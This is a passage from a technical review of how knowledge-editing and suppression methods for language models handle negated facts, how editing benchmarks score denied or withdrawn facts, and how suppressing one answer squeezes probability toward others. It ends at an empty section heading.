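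A different key would weaken the edit but not reverse it. Suppose that in the numerical example "It is not true that" lowers **k**ᵀC⁻¹**k**′ from 9 to 3. The name would then receive 3/10 of the intended change instead of 9/10. The model might return to "French" and produce "It is not true that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is French". That sentence is correct for an edited model, but the model would produce it because the edit had failed to take effect. A large drop is less likely because ROME averages its key over random opening words so that the edit works whatever comes before the name.

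Putting the negation first in the training sentence, as in "It is not true that", may not help either. In Meng and colleagues' formula, the key comes from random words plus the name, so the sentence's opening doesn't affect the key. An implementation that kept the opening could produce a different key, but the edit would then work best for prompts that begin the same way.

Another option is to edit at the last token of the prompt, after the model has read "not", so that the key would depend on the whole prompt. *BetaEdit* (2026) tested last-token editing on Llama 3, in experiments unrelated to negation. Efficacy had fallen to 54.7% after 300 successive edits, and the model was effectively corrupted by 2,000, whereas editing at the subject allowed 10,000 successive edits.

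### Crossing positive and negated edits

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine locate-then-edit methods: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT, EMMET, PMET, PRUNE, AdaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. They took facts from four datasets and made 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. Each edit had a positive form ("is English") and a negated form ("is not English"), and they tested the results of each form with both a positive and a negated prompt.

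They counted how often the edited model produced the target, and required every token to match. If the edit and the test are both positive or both negated, a high figure is good. If one is positive and the other negated, the target is the wrong answer and the figure should be low. These are the results for MEMIT:

| Model and dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
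|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3, ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3, MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3, Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5, Multi-CounterFact | 93.4% | 72.2% | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5, ZsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5, MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
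| Qwen2.5, Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0% | 14.8% | 43.6% | 39.4% |

The last column matters most to anyone who wants to teach a model that something is not the case. On Multi-CounterFact, the developer trains Llama 3 on sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and later prompts it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". In 81.5% of such cases, the model gives the answer that the training sentence denied. The dataset's targets are deliberately false, so the negated training sentences are mostly true (Darrieux's mother language was French), and training on them often makes the model assert something false.

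The third column alone would not show this. After the negated edits, Llama 3 completed "is not" with the target 97.8% of the time, but it would also score this high if it had learned only to say "English" whenever it saw the name.

The other eight editors gave similar results. With Llama 3 on Multi-CounterFact, the figure for a negated edit and a positive test ranged from 75.6% for MEMIT-LTI to 86.4% for AdaEdit and PMET. AlphaEdit, which has stronger protection for other knowledge, scored 83.0%. These scores probably aren't due to general damage from too many edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found that AlphaEdit stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

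In a few cases with Qwen2.5, the negation had the opposite of its intended effect. After negated AlphaEdit edits on ZsRE, for example, the model produced the target more often in positive tests (75.8%) than in negated ones (68.7%).

Liu and colleagues summarise each editor with a *rectified efficacy*, which is the average of the two figures that should be high minus the average of the two that should be low. An editor that perfectly distinguished "is" from "is not" would score 100. With Llama 3, MEMIT scored 22.6 on Multi-CounterFact and 9.9 on ZsRE.

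All these negated edits denied something that the model didn't already produce. A developer correcting an error would more often have a model that wrongly outputs "Rome". The edit would then train the model to produce "Rome" after "was not born in". Many models already repeat their answer after the negated phrase, so the editor might change little, and any change it did make could strengthen "Rome". Liu and colleagues didn't test this case.

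### The exception of Wiki-CounterFact

On Wiki-CounterFact, models edited with a positive fact rarely produced its target after "not". Across the nine editors, the rate was 4.2% to 8.2% with Llama 3 and 2.2% to 14.8% with Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues' tables show that rates of unwanted output were usually lower on this dataset than on the others, although they write the opposite in their text. The tables also contradict their statement that every method collapsed entirely on every dataset.

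Although Llama 3 seldom wrote out the target after "not" on Wiki-CounterFact, it usually still gave the target a higher probability than the original answer. By this older, more lenient measure, MEMIT's positive edits leaked into 80.3% of negated tests on Wiki-CounterFact, compared with 91.4% on Multi-CounterFact. One possible reason the model seldom wrote out the target is that some targets in Wiki-CounterFact are long names, such as "British Broadcasting Corporation", and a single different token counts as a mismatch. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same model produced the full target in 77.5% of positive tests. Perhaps "not" led it to continue with some other phrase.

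The exception also doesn't extend to negated edits. After MEMIT edits with "is not", Llama 3 still produced the denied target in 43.6% of positive tests on Wiki-CounterFact. On this dataset, a "not" in the test prompt therefore affected the model's output much more than a "not" in the training sentence.

### How much is the model's own fault?

Liu and colleagues blame the editing method. They compare it to an adversarial attack, in which someone adds a little meaningless noise to a picture of a panda so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. An editor likewise searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. They argue that this encourages shortcuts, such as a direct link between "Darrieux" and "English" that bypasses the words in between.

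However, unedited models also have trouble with "not", and the study has no baseline for how often the unedited Llama 3 would have completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it did so 70% of the time, a leak of 69.4% after an edit to "English" would only show that the model treats its new answer the way it treated its old one. The edit would then have worked rather well, because the model would treat "English" like any other fact it had learned.

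Other research suggests that such a baseline would be high. Dividing 69.4% by 98.2%, MEMIT's efficacy on the positive prompt, gives a repetition rate of roughly 71%. Yoon and colleagues found that unedited Llama 3.1-8B repeated its correct answers to 57% of negated questions from PopQA and 86% from RippleEdits, though the comparison is rough because the model version and questions differed. For the same editor and model, the same calculation gives 91% on ZsRE and 8% on Wiki-CounterFact, which suggests that prompt wording or scoring also has a large effect.

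The results for negated edits are harder to excuse, because the test prompt has no "not" for the model to overlook. Other work provides a baseline. Fang and colleagues report that before any editing, Llama 3 preferred the false target to the original answer in only 7.85% of CounterFact cases, and Suresh and Hariharan measured 7.80% when they repeated the experiment. The same measure was 93.8% after MEMIT's negated edits, so the edits clearly caused the increase.

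The model's poor handling of negation may have contributed earlier, when the editor searched for the value, because that search relies on how the model processes "is not". In a model that handled negation well, a vector meaning that English is Darrieux's mother language would make "English" less likely after "not", so the search would tend to move away from such vectors. In a model where "not" has almost no effect, almost any vector that promotes "English" after "is not" will also promote it after "is". But the search can also settle on a vector that ordinary text would never produce, and then good handling of negation might not prevent the failure. Liu and colleagues suspect this kind of shortcut, but their evidence comes only from the answers, and they did not look for it inside the models.

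Two additions to the experiment would help separate the causes. One is to run the negated prompts on the unedited models and count how often they repeat the old answer. The other is to edit only the facts for which the unedited model handles "not" correctly, then test again. If the target still appeared after negated edits as often as before, the editor would be the main problem. Teaching the same sentences by ordinary fine-tuning would also be useful, because all nine methods in the study were locate-then-edit methods.

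### True-or-false questions after an edit

After a positive edit, Liu and colleagues also told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and answer "True" or "False" to a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", where "True" is the correct answer according to the edit. With MEMIT and Qwen2.5 on Multi-CounterFact, efficacy was 93.4% but accuracy on these questions was only 37.3%. Llama 3 scored higher on both, at 98.2% and 64.6%.

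The 37.3% accuracy should be compared with zero, the score of an editor that changed nothing, rather than with guessing. Liu and colleagues left out cases in which the model had said "true" both before and after the edit, and cases in which it had given neither answer beforehand. In most of the remaining cases, the model had first called the statement false. The edit changed the verdict from "false" to "true" in 37.3% of the remaining cases. In the others, it changed how the model completed the sentence, but left its verdict at "false" or changed it from "true" to "false".

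This gap is unsurprising, because the editor set the value to make the model output "English" in one kind of sentence. Nothing trained the model to output "True" when "English" is already in the text. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally as "surface compliance", in which editors score well on benchmarks because the model mimics the target without its underlying belief changing.

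The gap varied widely. For MEMIT, accuracy ranged from 32.8% to 64.6% across the four datasets with Llama 3, and from 13.6% to 48.8% with Qwen2.5. A few combinations of editor, model and dataset showed no drop. EMMET's edits to Qwen2.5 on MQuAKE, for example, had an efficacy of 38.2% and an accuracy of 74.1%, so the model accepted the new claim more often than it produced it.

These questions test whether a model accepts the new claim, not whether it denies the old one. An edited model that labels "English" true may still label "French" true. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that this can happen after fine-tuning on updated facts. The models gave the new answer when they had to produce one, but could judge both the old and new answers correct.

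A more direct test would have been to ask the true-or-false question after a negated edit. After training the model on "is not English", one would ask whether "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true. The existing results suggest that many models, especially Qwen2.5, would still answer "False". That answer alone would not be evidence that the edit taught a denial, because the model might have answered "False" before the edit too, and might now complete the sentence with "English". Such evidence would require the verdict to change from "true" to "false" and the model to stop completing the sentence with "English".

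### AlphaEdit and "negated knowledge"

In the same month, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) published *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, which includes an experiment that sounds like a direct attempt to edit denials into a model. They mainly studied whether models can spot *hallucinations*, meaning statements that contradict the facts or a supplied text. They collected 1,950 statements and added one "not" to each, which made true statements false and false ones true. For example, "The Messenger starred Michael Sheen" is false, since the film's male lead was Robert Sheehan, and "The Messenger did not star Michael Sheen" is true.

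The models did much worse on the negated versions. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B correctly classified 73.6% of the original statements from HaluEval, one of the three sources, but only 50.7% of the negated ones. True and false statements were equally common in this part of the test, so 50.7% is about what guessing would give. The models tended to label any negated statement a hallucination.

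Seo and colleagues then used AlphaEdit to put "negated knowledge" into layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B. They tried 1,000 statements from the dataset that accompanied ROME and, separately, up to 1,000 facts from the background material of each test. With the first set, performance on negated statements improved slightly and performance on the original statements mostly held up, though it fell on one of the three sources, a collection of biographies. They concluded that editing changed the model's behaviour without solving the problem. They left out ROME and MEMIT because both markedly reduced performance on the original statements.

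Seo and colleagues produced the "negated knowledge" by having GPT-4o rewrite each positive fact to include a negation while keeping the meaning identical, so it did not consist of ordinary denials. In one of their examples, the fact that *The Secret Life of Bees* is a teen drama became a statement that it has no genre except teen drama. This is stronger than the original because it rules out other genres, but it still names the right genre. In another example, "Teen drama includes A Walk to Remember as an example" became "Teen drama does not exclude A Walk to Remember", a double negative that amounts to a positive claim.

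An editor that ignored the negation in such sentences would do little harm. If it took "Teen drama" as the target and linked it to *The Secret Life of Bees*, the model would end up with the association that the original fact expressed. The failure that Liu and colleagues found, in which the model asserts what the training sentence denies, could hardly occur here. The evaluation wouldn't have detected it anyway, because it measured how well the model classified statements in general and didn't test the edited facts individually. In the set taken from ROME's data, the edited facts didn't come from the test material, so a small gain there more likely reflects a change in how readily the model classifies negated sentences as hallucinations than learning about particular facts.

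## How editing benchmarks treat denied and withdrawn facts

Liu and colleagues had to add their own negated prompts to four existing datasets to test how editing methods handle negation. Without those prompts, most of the edits would have looked successful. Most standard tests check only whether a model has learned the new fact, not whether it has dropped the old one.

### What the benchmarks ask

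CounterFact contains 21,919 deliberately false edits, such as one that places the Louvre in Rome. It tests whether an edit takes effect (efficacy), whether it holds for reworded prompts, and whether it leaves similar subjects that share the old object unchanged (specificity). Zero-Shot Relation Extraction (ZsRE) makes similar checks with questions instead of unfinished sentences.

Later benchmarks also test what follows from an edit. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that depend on the changed facts. For example, if an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse should change too. After ROME edited GPT-J, the model recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of these multi-hop questions correctly, down from 40.5% before the edits. RippleEdits, from Cohen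 and colleagues, checks several kinds of consequence, as well as facts that an edit should leave unchanged. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines six datasets into KnowEdit, which covers inserting, modifying and erasing knowledge.

The benchmarks score answers in different ways, and Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared the first four:

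| Benchmark | What the edited model has to produce | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | The new object, and the old one for similar subjects | The right object is more probable than the wrong one |
| ZsRE | The new object, and unrelated facts | The share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks first |
| MQuAKE | An answer that depends on the new object | The answer appears in the model's text for at least one of three wordings |
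| RippleEdits | Consequences of the edit, and facts that should survive it | The right object appears within 20 tokens |
| KnowEdit | The new object, its consequences and unrelated facts, or "I don't know" in one dataset | For facts, the model's top answer is the target |

A model can do all this without rejecting the old fact. Suppose a developer changes Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English, and the edited model gives these answers:

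| Prompt | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is | "English" | Pass |
| Danielle Darrieux grew up speaking | "English" | Pass |
| The mother language of Marcel Proust is | "French" | Pass |
| In which country did Danielle Darrieux's mother language originate? | "England" | Pass |
| Danielle Darrieux's profession was | "actress" | Pass |
| True or false: Danielle Darrieux's mother language is French | "True" | Not tested |
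| The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not | "English" | Not tested |

This imaginary model gets full marks, although it affirms the old fact and contradicts the new one as soon as the prompt contains "not".

RippleEdits comes closest to testing the last prompt. For relations with several objects, it uses prompts like "The award received by [subject] which is not [new award] is", where the correct answer is one of the subject's other awards. A model that ignored "not" would tend to name the new award and fail. But these prompts make up only about 2% of the benchmark, and they are meant to check that the edit preserved the other awards. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the model lost those awards or overlooked the "not".

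Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effects of an edit as the triples that a model has to add, modify or delete. But their questions all expect an object as the answer, so a model gets no credit for deleting a triple, and they count abstaining as a type of error. They examined 200 failures for each combination of model and method. Answers like "unknown" or "a mystery" made up 45% of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits, and 71% when the new fact was in the prompt instead. Those answers were wrong because each question had a known answer. If a fact had lapsed without a successor, "unknown" might have been the best reply.

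KnowEdit rewards "I don't know" only in its erasure dataset, which supplies 80 of its 5,653 test items. The dataset is about privacy, so when asked for John Smith's address, the edited model should answer "I don't know" instead of "1234 Oak Street". ROME achieved this for 68 of the 80 items in Llama 2, but only about half of the model's answers to other questions stayed the same. MEMIT succeeded on 39 items, and three of the eight methods succeeded on none.

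This is a weak test of withdrawal. The edit target is "I don't know", so an editing method can handle the task like any other replacement. That answer is also consistent with denial, suspension of belief and ignorance. A true-or-false question about 1234 Oak Street would help to distinguish them.

### When the new answer only has to beat the old one

CounterFact counts the Darrieux edit as successful if

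$$p(\text{English}) > p(\text{French})$$

when the model completes the prompt. An edited model that gives "English" 4%, "French" 3% and other words the remaining 93% passes, although it will usually say something else. It passes even if "French" had only 1% before the edit, because the rule ignores whether the old answer has become less likely.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues reported how often models passed this test and the average gap between the two probabilities. When they fine-tuned GPT-J with a limit on how much its weights could change, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 72.9% of cases, but the average gap was only 12.9 percentage points. After MEMIT edits, the new answer was more probable for 94.4% of reworded prompts, with an average gap of 42.1 points. The unedited model already passed in 44.6% of cases. Many of the facts were figures such as populations, and the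 unedited model probably gave the old and new figures similar probabilities.

The choice of rule can also change which editor looks best. In Pohl and colleagues' tests of four editors on GPT-J, MEMIT came first on CounterFact by this rule, with 86.6%, but third, with 46.2%, when they checked the text the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues avoid the rule for facts because a higher probability for the target doesn't guarantee that the model will produce it.

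Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, found an even larger gap between preferring an answer and giving it. They trained small add-on modules to answer according to the date, for example "Boston" before a user's change of preference and "Seattle" after it. In early runs, the model preferred the old answer in 88% of cases for dates before the change, and the new answer in 79% for dates after it. In a later test, the model had to write both answers, and the test used an interval after the change that the training had left out. It got none of the 62 pairs right. Some of this drop must come from the unfamiliar interval rather than the difference in scoring.

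The rule doesn't apply to a negated edit, because "The painter was not born in Rome" supplies no second city to compare with Rome. Searching the model's text for a word also works badly. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a model tested on where Alcide De Gasperi worked. The expected answer was "Rome", and the model passed because it went on to write that he was *born* in Rome. Such mistakes would be routine with negated facts, since "She was not born in Rome" contains the same city name as the claim it denies.

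A scorer therefore has to read the whole answer. Pohl and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B as a judge, and it agreed with human raters on 90% to 96% of answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 88% to 92% for exact matching. They compared only 200 examples, none of which tested denials, so a language model's advantage over exact matching could be larger for negated facts.

### Facts that lapse without a successor

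Ammar Khodja and colleagues built WikiFactDiff from Wikidata as it stood on 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023. They sorted the changes into types, which show how narrow CounterFact is:

| Type of update | What happens | WikiFactDiff | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplaceObject | One object gives way to another | 32,875 | 21,919 |
| Archive | Every listed object lapses and nothing replaces it | 2,798 | 0 |
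| AddObject | A new object joins those that still hold | 1,533 | 0 |
| AddRelation | A known subject gains its first object for a relation, such as a date of death | 155,105 | 0 |
| AddEntity | A new subject appears, such as ChatGPT | 132,857 | 0 |
| Other | Rarer combinations | 2,520 | 0 |
| Total | | 327,688 | 21,919 |

Archive cases, in which a fact stops being true and nothing replaces it, make up less than 1% of all updates. A footballer leaving a club without joining another would be an example. Most of the other updates only add information, and Archive cases make up nearly 8% of the updates in which a fact stopped being true. Not every relation allows a fact to be removed without a replacement. Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that removing Japan's population without supplying a new figure makes no sense.

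However, Archive cases cover only updates, not corrections such as "The painter was not born in Rome". The dataset also leaves out "no value" entries, so an Archive case can't show whether the footballer now has no club or Wikidata just lists no new one.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested editors on 10,412 replacements, the only type of edit that existing algorithms could handle, and left the other types for future work. Testing those would also have required a change to their measure of efficacy, which compares the probabilities of the old and new objects.

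At least some later editing methods keep the same definition. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (April 2026) still describes an edit as replacing an outdated object with a new one. Neighbouring fields do have tests for lapsed facts. *EMERGE* (2025), a benchmark for updating knowledge graphs, includes the question of whether a passage implies that a triple no longer holds. For example, if a passage says Kate Lehrer was married to Jim Lehrer "until his death in 2020", then (Kate Lehrer, spouse, Jim Lehrer) has lapsed, and no new spouse takes his place. But this tests whether a model can read a passage, not how an edit affects the model.

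Researchers who delete facts from models usually test whether prompts can still recover the old answer. In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026), deleting Avery Collins's employer, Northbridge University, counts as successful if direct questions, paraphrases, cloze probes and reversed questions all fail to recover the name. Siavoshian and colleagues stored facts in removable units. When they removed some units, recall of the facts in them fell from 98% to 1%, while recall of the other facts stayed at 97%. Neither test distinguishes a model that denies the old fact from one that neither affirms nor denies it.

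*HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, has rules for deleted information. An agent passes if it says "I don't have that information" or, after a specific allergy is deleted, "No food allergies". It fails if it reveals the deleted value in any way, even while saying that someone removed it. The two passing answers express very different beliefs, and "No food allergies" could be dangerous if a user deleted the entry because it was unconfirmed. "She isn't allergic to peanuts" would fail because it names the deleted allergy, although an agent should say exactly that if the entry was a mistake. The rule makes sense for protecting private information, but not for correcting errors.

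### Models that affirm both answers

*The Future of Facts* (May 2026) tested directly whether models discard an old fact when they learn a new one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre invented 150 facts on subjects such as medicine and politics, so that none could have been in the models' earlier training data. One was that the drug Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten training sentences for each fact and used them to fine-tune all the weights of eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

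They then gave every fact a new answer, rewrote the sentences to match, and continued training. The models soon gave the new answer to open questions and almost stopped giving the old one. But when the researchers asked them to judge an answer, the models still accepted the old one as well as the new one. The paper calls this a "multi-verse" state.

The models weren't simply agreeing with everything. The researchers asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, and accuracy stayed close to its original level on control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A harder control would pair the invented disease with a third invented drug, because a model might reject Hoibalbali as a malaria cure using only its existing information about malaria.

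The choice of facts raises a more serious doubt, because some of them allow more than one true answer. One of the original training sentences was "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", and a disease can have more than one cure. If a later sentence names a different cure, a reader has no reason to conclude that Hoibalbali doesn't work, so accepting both answers is reasonable. Separate results for functional relations, which allow only one answer, would show how often the models accepted two answers that can't both be true.

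Researchers asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a given song held a given position on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart on which only one song holds each position, in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that held the position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten, and the effect was strongest for songs only one week away. This may reflect confusion about dates more than a failure to stop treating old facts as current, especially since Gemini 3 Flash made the mistake about equally often with earlier and later weeks.

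A test that relies on open questions misses the multi-verse state because softmax limits the combined probability of all possible answers to 1. If the new drug has a probability of 0.95, the old one, Hoibalbali, can have at most 0.05. But "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" and the same true-or-false question about the new drug are separate prompts, so a model can answer "True" to both with a probability of 0.95. Training that raises the new answer's probability therefore lowers the old one's on open questions, but it need not change the model's verdict on the old claim, since the training sentences included no statement that the old answer was wrong.

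An old fact can also affect answers to questions that depend on it. In one edit from *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (2024), Satyajit Ray's child changes from Sandip Ray to Kisshomaru Ueshiba. Satyajit Ray created the detective Feluda, so when asked for the citizenship of the child of Feluda's creator, the edited model should answer Japanese instead of Indian. Edited models often gave the original answers to such questions. This happened less often in GPT-2 XL as the method erased the old facts more strongly.

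*The Future of Facts* also gives a reason to distrust tests that check only whether the old answer is gone. When the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts but remained much better at recognising them. A model that no longer produces "Hoibalbali" may therefore still affirm the claim when it appears in a prompt. The same could happen after a deletion that passes a recall test.

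Judging an answer can be easier than producing one. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score only about half the time, but it rejected 88% of the wrong scores. A model can evidently recognize a wrong answer without being able to supply the right one, as a negated edit requires.

### Test questions for one negated edit

Suppose a model used to say that the painter was born in Rome. A developer now wants it either to deny this or to suspend belief, depending on the new evidence. The developer could ask these six questions, and state in each true-or-false question that "not settled" is an acceptable reply:

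| Type of question | Example | Right answer after a denial | Right answer after suspension of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Where was the painter born? | "Not in Rome, but I don't know where", or a hedged guess such as "possibly Milan" | "I don't know. It may have been Rome" |
| Denied claim | True or false: the painter was born in Rome | "False" | "Not settled" |
| Alternative | True or false: the painter was born in Milan | "Not settled" | "Not settled" |
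| Negated prompt | True or false: the painter was not born in Rome | "True" | "Not settled" |
| Consequence | True or false: the painter was born in the capital of Italy | "False" | "Not settled" |
| Unrelated fact | True or false: Sophia Loren was born in Rome | "True" | "True" |

The first two questions detect opposite faults. Even if a model labelled the claim false, the open question would expose the failure Liu and colleagues found, in which the model asserts what the edit denied. A model in the multi-verse state could pass the open question but fail the second.

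The other questions detect shortcuts. A model that has learned to call every claim about the painter false will get the Milan question wrong, and one that has learned to avoid Rome will get the Sophia Loren question wrong. The question about a consequence tests whether the edit has changed more than the model's response to the word "Rome".

The negated prompt is a true-or-false question because a model could correctly fill the blank in "The painter was not born in ___" just by writing "Rome" whenever her name appears.

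Testing for suspension of belief takes one more check, because a model that knows nothing about the painter could give nearly all the answers in the last column. The developer could ask the model which cities are plausible and why.

The developer should ask all six questions before and after the edit to see which answers have changed. The score also depends on whether a benchmark averages the answers or requires all six to be right for the same edit. If a model answered each question correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, its average would be 90%, but it would get all six right for only 53% of edits.

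## Lowering belief in a false claim without supplying another

A developer who knows only that the painter was not born in Rome could leave out the negated sentence and train the model to answer "Rome" less often. This method, called *suppression*, minimises p(o | s, r), the probability of the old object given the subject and relation. It needs no edit target, so the developer does not have to supply another birthplace. The probability that "Rome" loses still has to go to other words, and the training method determines which ones, even if the developer does not specify any.

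### Fact erasure

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested suppression, which they called *fact erasure*. For their prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", an ordinary edit would raise the probability of a false target such as "Sweden", whereas erasure lowers the probability of "Spain". They used GPT-J and facts from CounterFact, and kept only the facts that the model completed correctly, about a third of those they tried. They also required the right answer to have a probability of at least 2%, so that there was something to erase. This left 489 facts. The editing methods were ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning with a cap on how far each weight could move, applied to one layer or five.

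Erasing "Spain" seems to have been easy. Hase and colleagues report no average success rate for erasure, but they tuned each editor on 100 facts to achieve *at most* 99% of the largest possible change in the target's probability, and they remark that the editors can easily exceed that. They set this limit to protect the answers to reworded prompts and to prompts about similar subjects.

Hase and colleagues mainly asked whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in editing it. They estimated each fact's location with the noise-and-restore method of Meng and colleagues, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. The choice of which layer to edit explained between 64% and 93% of the variation in erasure scores, depending on the editor. Adding the estimated location of each fact raised this by at most 0.3 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override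 information that the model adds in other layers. If so, a model that no longer answers "Spain" may still contain the original information in layers that the edit didn't change.

None of their scores measures what the model answers instead of "Spain". They also didn't test negated prompts, where erasure could have the wrong effect. Since ROME and MEMIT take effect before the model reaches any "not", an edit that makes "Rome" less likely after "The painter was born in" will also tend to make it less likely after "The painter was not born in". A model that had come to deny the claim should be more likely to write "Rome" there.

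### Where the probability goes

Consider again the model that gives the painter's birthplace as Rome with probability 0.60, Milan 0.25, Turin 0.10 and elsewhere 0.05, and treat "elsewhere" as a single answer. Suppose that training changes the softmax scores directly and takes one step of size 1 in the direction that lowers log p(Rome) fastest. The scores then change by

$$\Delta z_{\text{Rome}} = -(1-p_{\text{Rome}}), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\,p_i \quad (i \neq \text{Rome})$$

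Rome's score falls by 0.40, while Milan's rises by 0.25, Turin's by 0.10 and elsewhere's by 0.05. The other scores rise because raising them also reduces Rome's share of the total. Raising Milan's score reduces that share more than raising Turin's does, since Milan already makes up a larger part of the softmax sum.

| | Rome | Milan | Turin | Elsewhere | Milan ÷ Turin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
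| After 1 step | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| After 2 steps | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 3.7 |
| After 3 steps | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 5.4 |
| After 5 steps | 0.004 | 0.934 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 21 |
| Conditioning on "not Rome" | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.5 |

After five steps, the model assigns Milan a far higher probability than it ever assigned Rome, although nobody has given it evidence for Milan. Turin's probability rises at first, then drops to less than half its starting value. If Milan is also wrong, the developer has unintentionally replaced a moderately confident false belief with a very confident one.

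Conditioning leaves the ratio of Milan to Turin at 2.5. A suppression step multiplies that ratio by e raised to the difference between their probabilities, which is e^0.15, or about 1.16, for the first step. Each step widens the difference, so the next multiplier is larger.

The choice of loss mostly affects how fast the scores change. Hase and colleagues define erasure as minimising p. *Gradient ascent*, a common method for making models forget training data, lowers log p. Hosseini and colleagues used the penalty −log(1 − p) on BERT. All three push the scores in the same direction, with step sizes in the proportions p, 1 and p/(1 − p). If the steps are small, Milan will therefore have about the same probability under all three when Rome reaches 2%. If training continues, steps on p and on the penalty shrink to nothing as Rome's probability does, but steps on log p don't. Rome's score keeps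 falling by almost 1 per step, and probability keeps moving to Milan long after the model has stopped answering "Rome".

Real training changes scores indirectly, by changing weights. If a developer trains only the final matrix W and leaves the vector **h** unchanged, the scores for that prompt change exactly as in the example, except for the size of the step. Training earlier layers also changes **h**, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

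### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the general result for this simple linear case, based on Ren's earlier work with Danica Sutherland. They call it the *squeezing effect*. A step that suppresses one answer always lowers that answer's probability and raises the probability of the strongest remaining answer. Other probable answers tend to gain, and improbable ones tend to lose. If the model already puts nearly all its probability on one answer, that answer may be the only one to gain.

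The effect is worse when the suppressed answer was already improbable. Suppose a reader correctly reports that the painter was not born in Turin, which had a probability of only 0.10. One step on log p(Turin) gives this result:

| | Rome | Milan | Turin | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| One step against Turin | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Conditioning on "not Turin" | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.06 |

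Turin's probability fell by about 0.07, but Rome's rose by nearly 0.13, with the rest coming from Milan and other answers. The correction about Turin was true, but it strengthened the false belief in Rome and lowered the probability of every alternative. This happens because the size of the step doesn't depend on how much probability there is to remove. Turin's score falls by 0.90 and Rome's rises by 0.60, even though the model had assigned Turin little probability.

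The choice of loss does help here. At p = 0.10, a step on p is a tenth the size of a step on log p, and a step on −log(1 − p) is a ninth the size, so either would leave Rome almost unchanged. This matters for negated facts because most false claims are ones a model doesn't make. Gradient ascent on such claims would mainly reinforce the model's existing answer, which is harmful if that answer is wrong, as with the painter.

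Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, also describe squeezing in reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model's correct solutions and penalise its incorrect ones. They say squeezing is why further training didn't steadily increase the share of competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved at least once in 128 attempts. Their remedy is to train the model from time to time on its own solutions, favouring those to which it assigns low probability. With a smaller model, this raised the share solved by 10 percentage points on one benchmark. A similar method might stop "Turin" and "elsewhere" from losing probability while a developer suppresses "Rome", but Huo and colleagues tested only mathematics.

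Results on factual questions suggest that the linear case is incomplete. When Yoon and colleagues penalised Gemma for repeating its answers to negated questions, many of the new answers were no longer of the right kind. If the probability had gone to the most likely remaining city, nearly all the new answers to questions about capitals would have been cities. A possible explanation from Ren is that a training step on one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts, to the extent that the model represents the prompts similarly. Penalising many different cities could therefore make cities in general less likely. Yoon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

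### Adding a positive example

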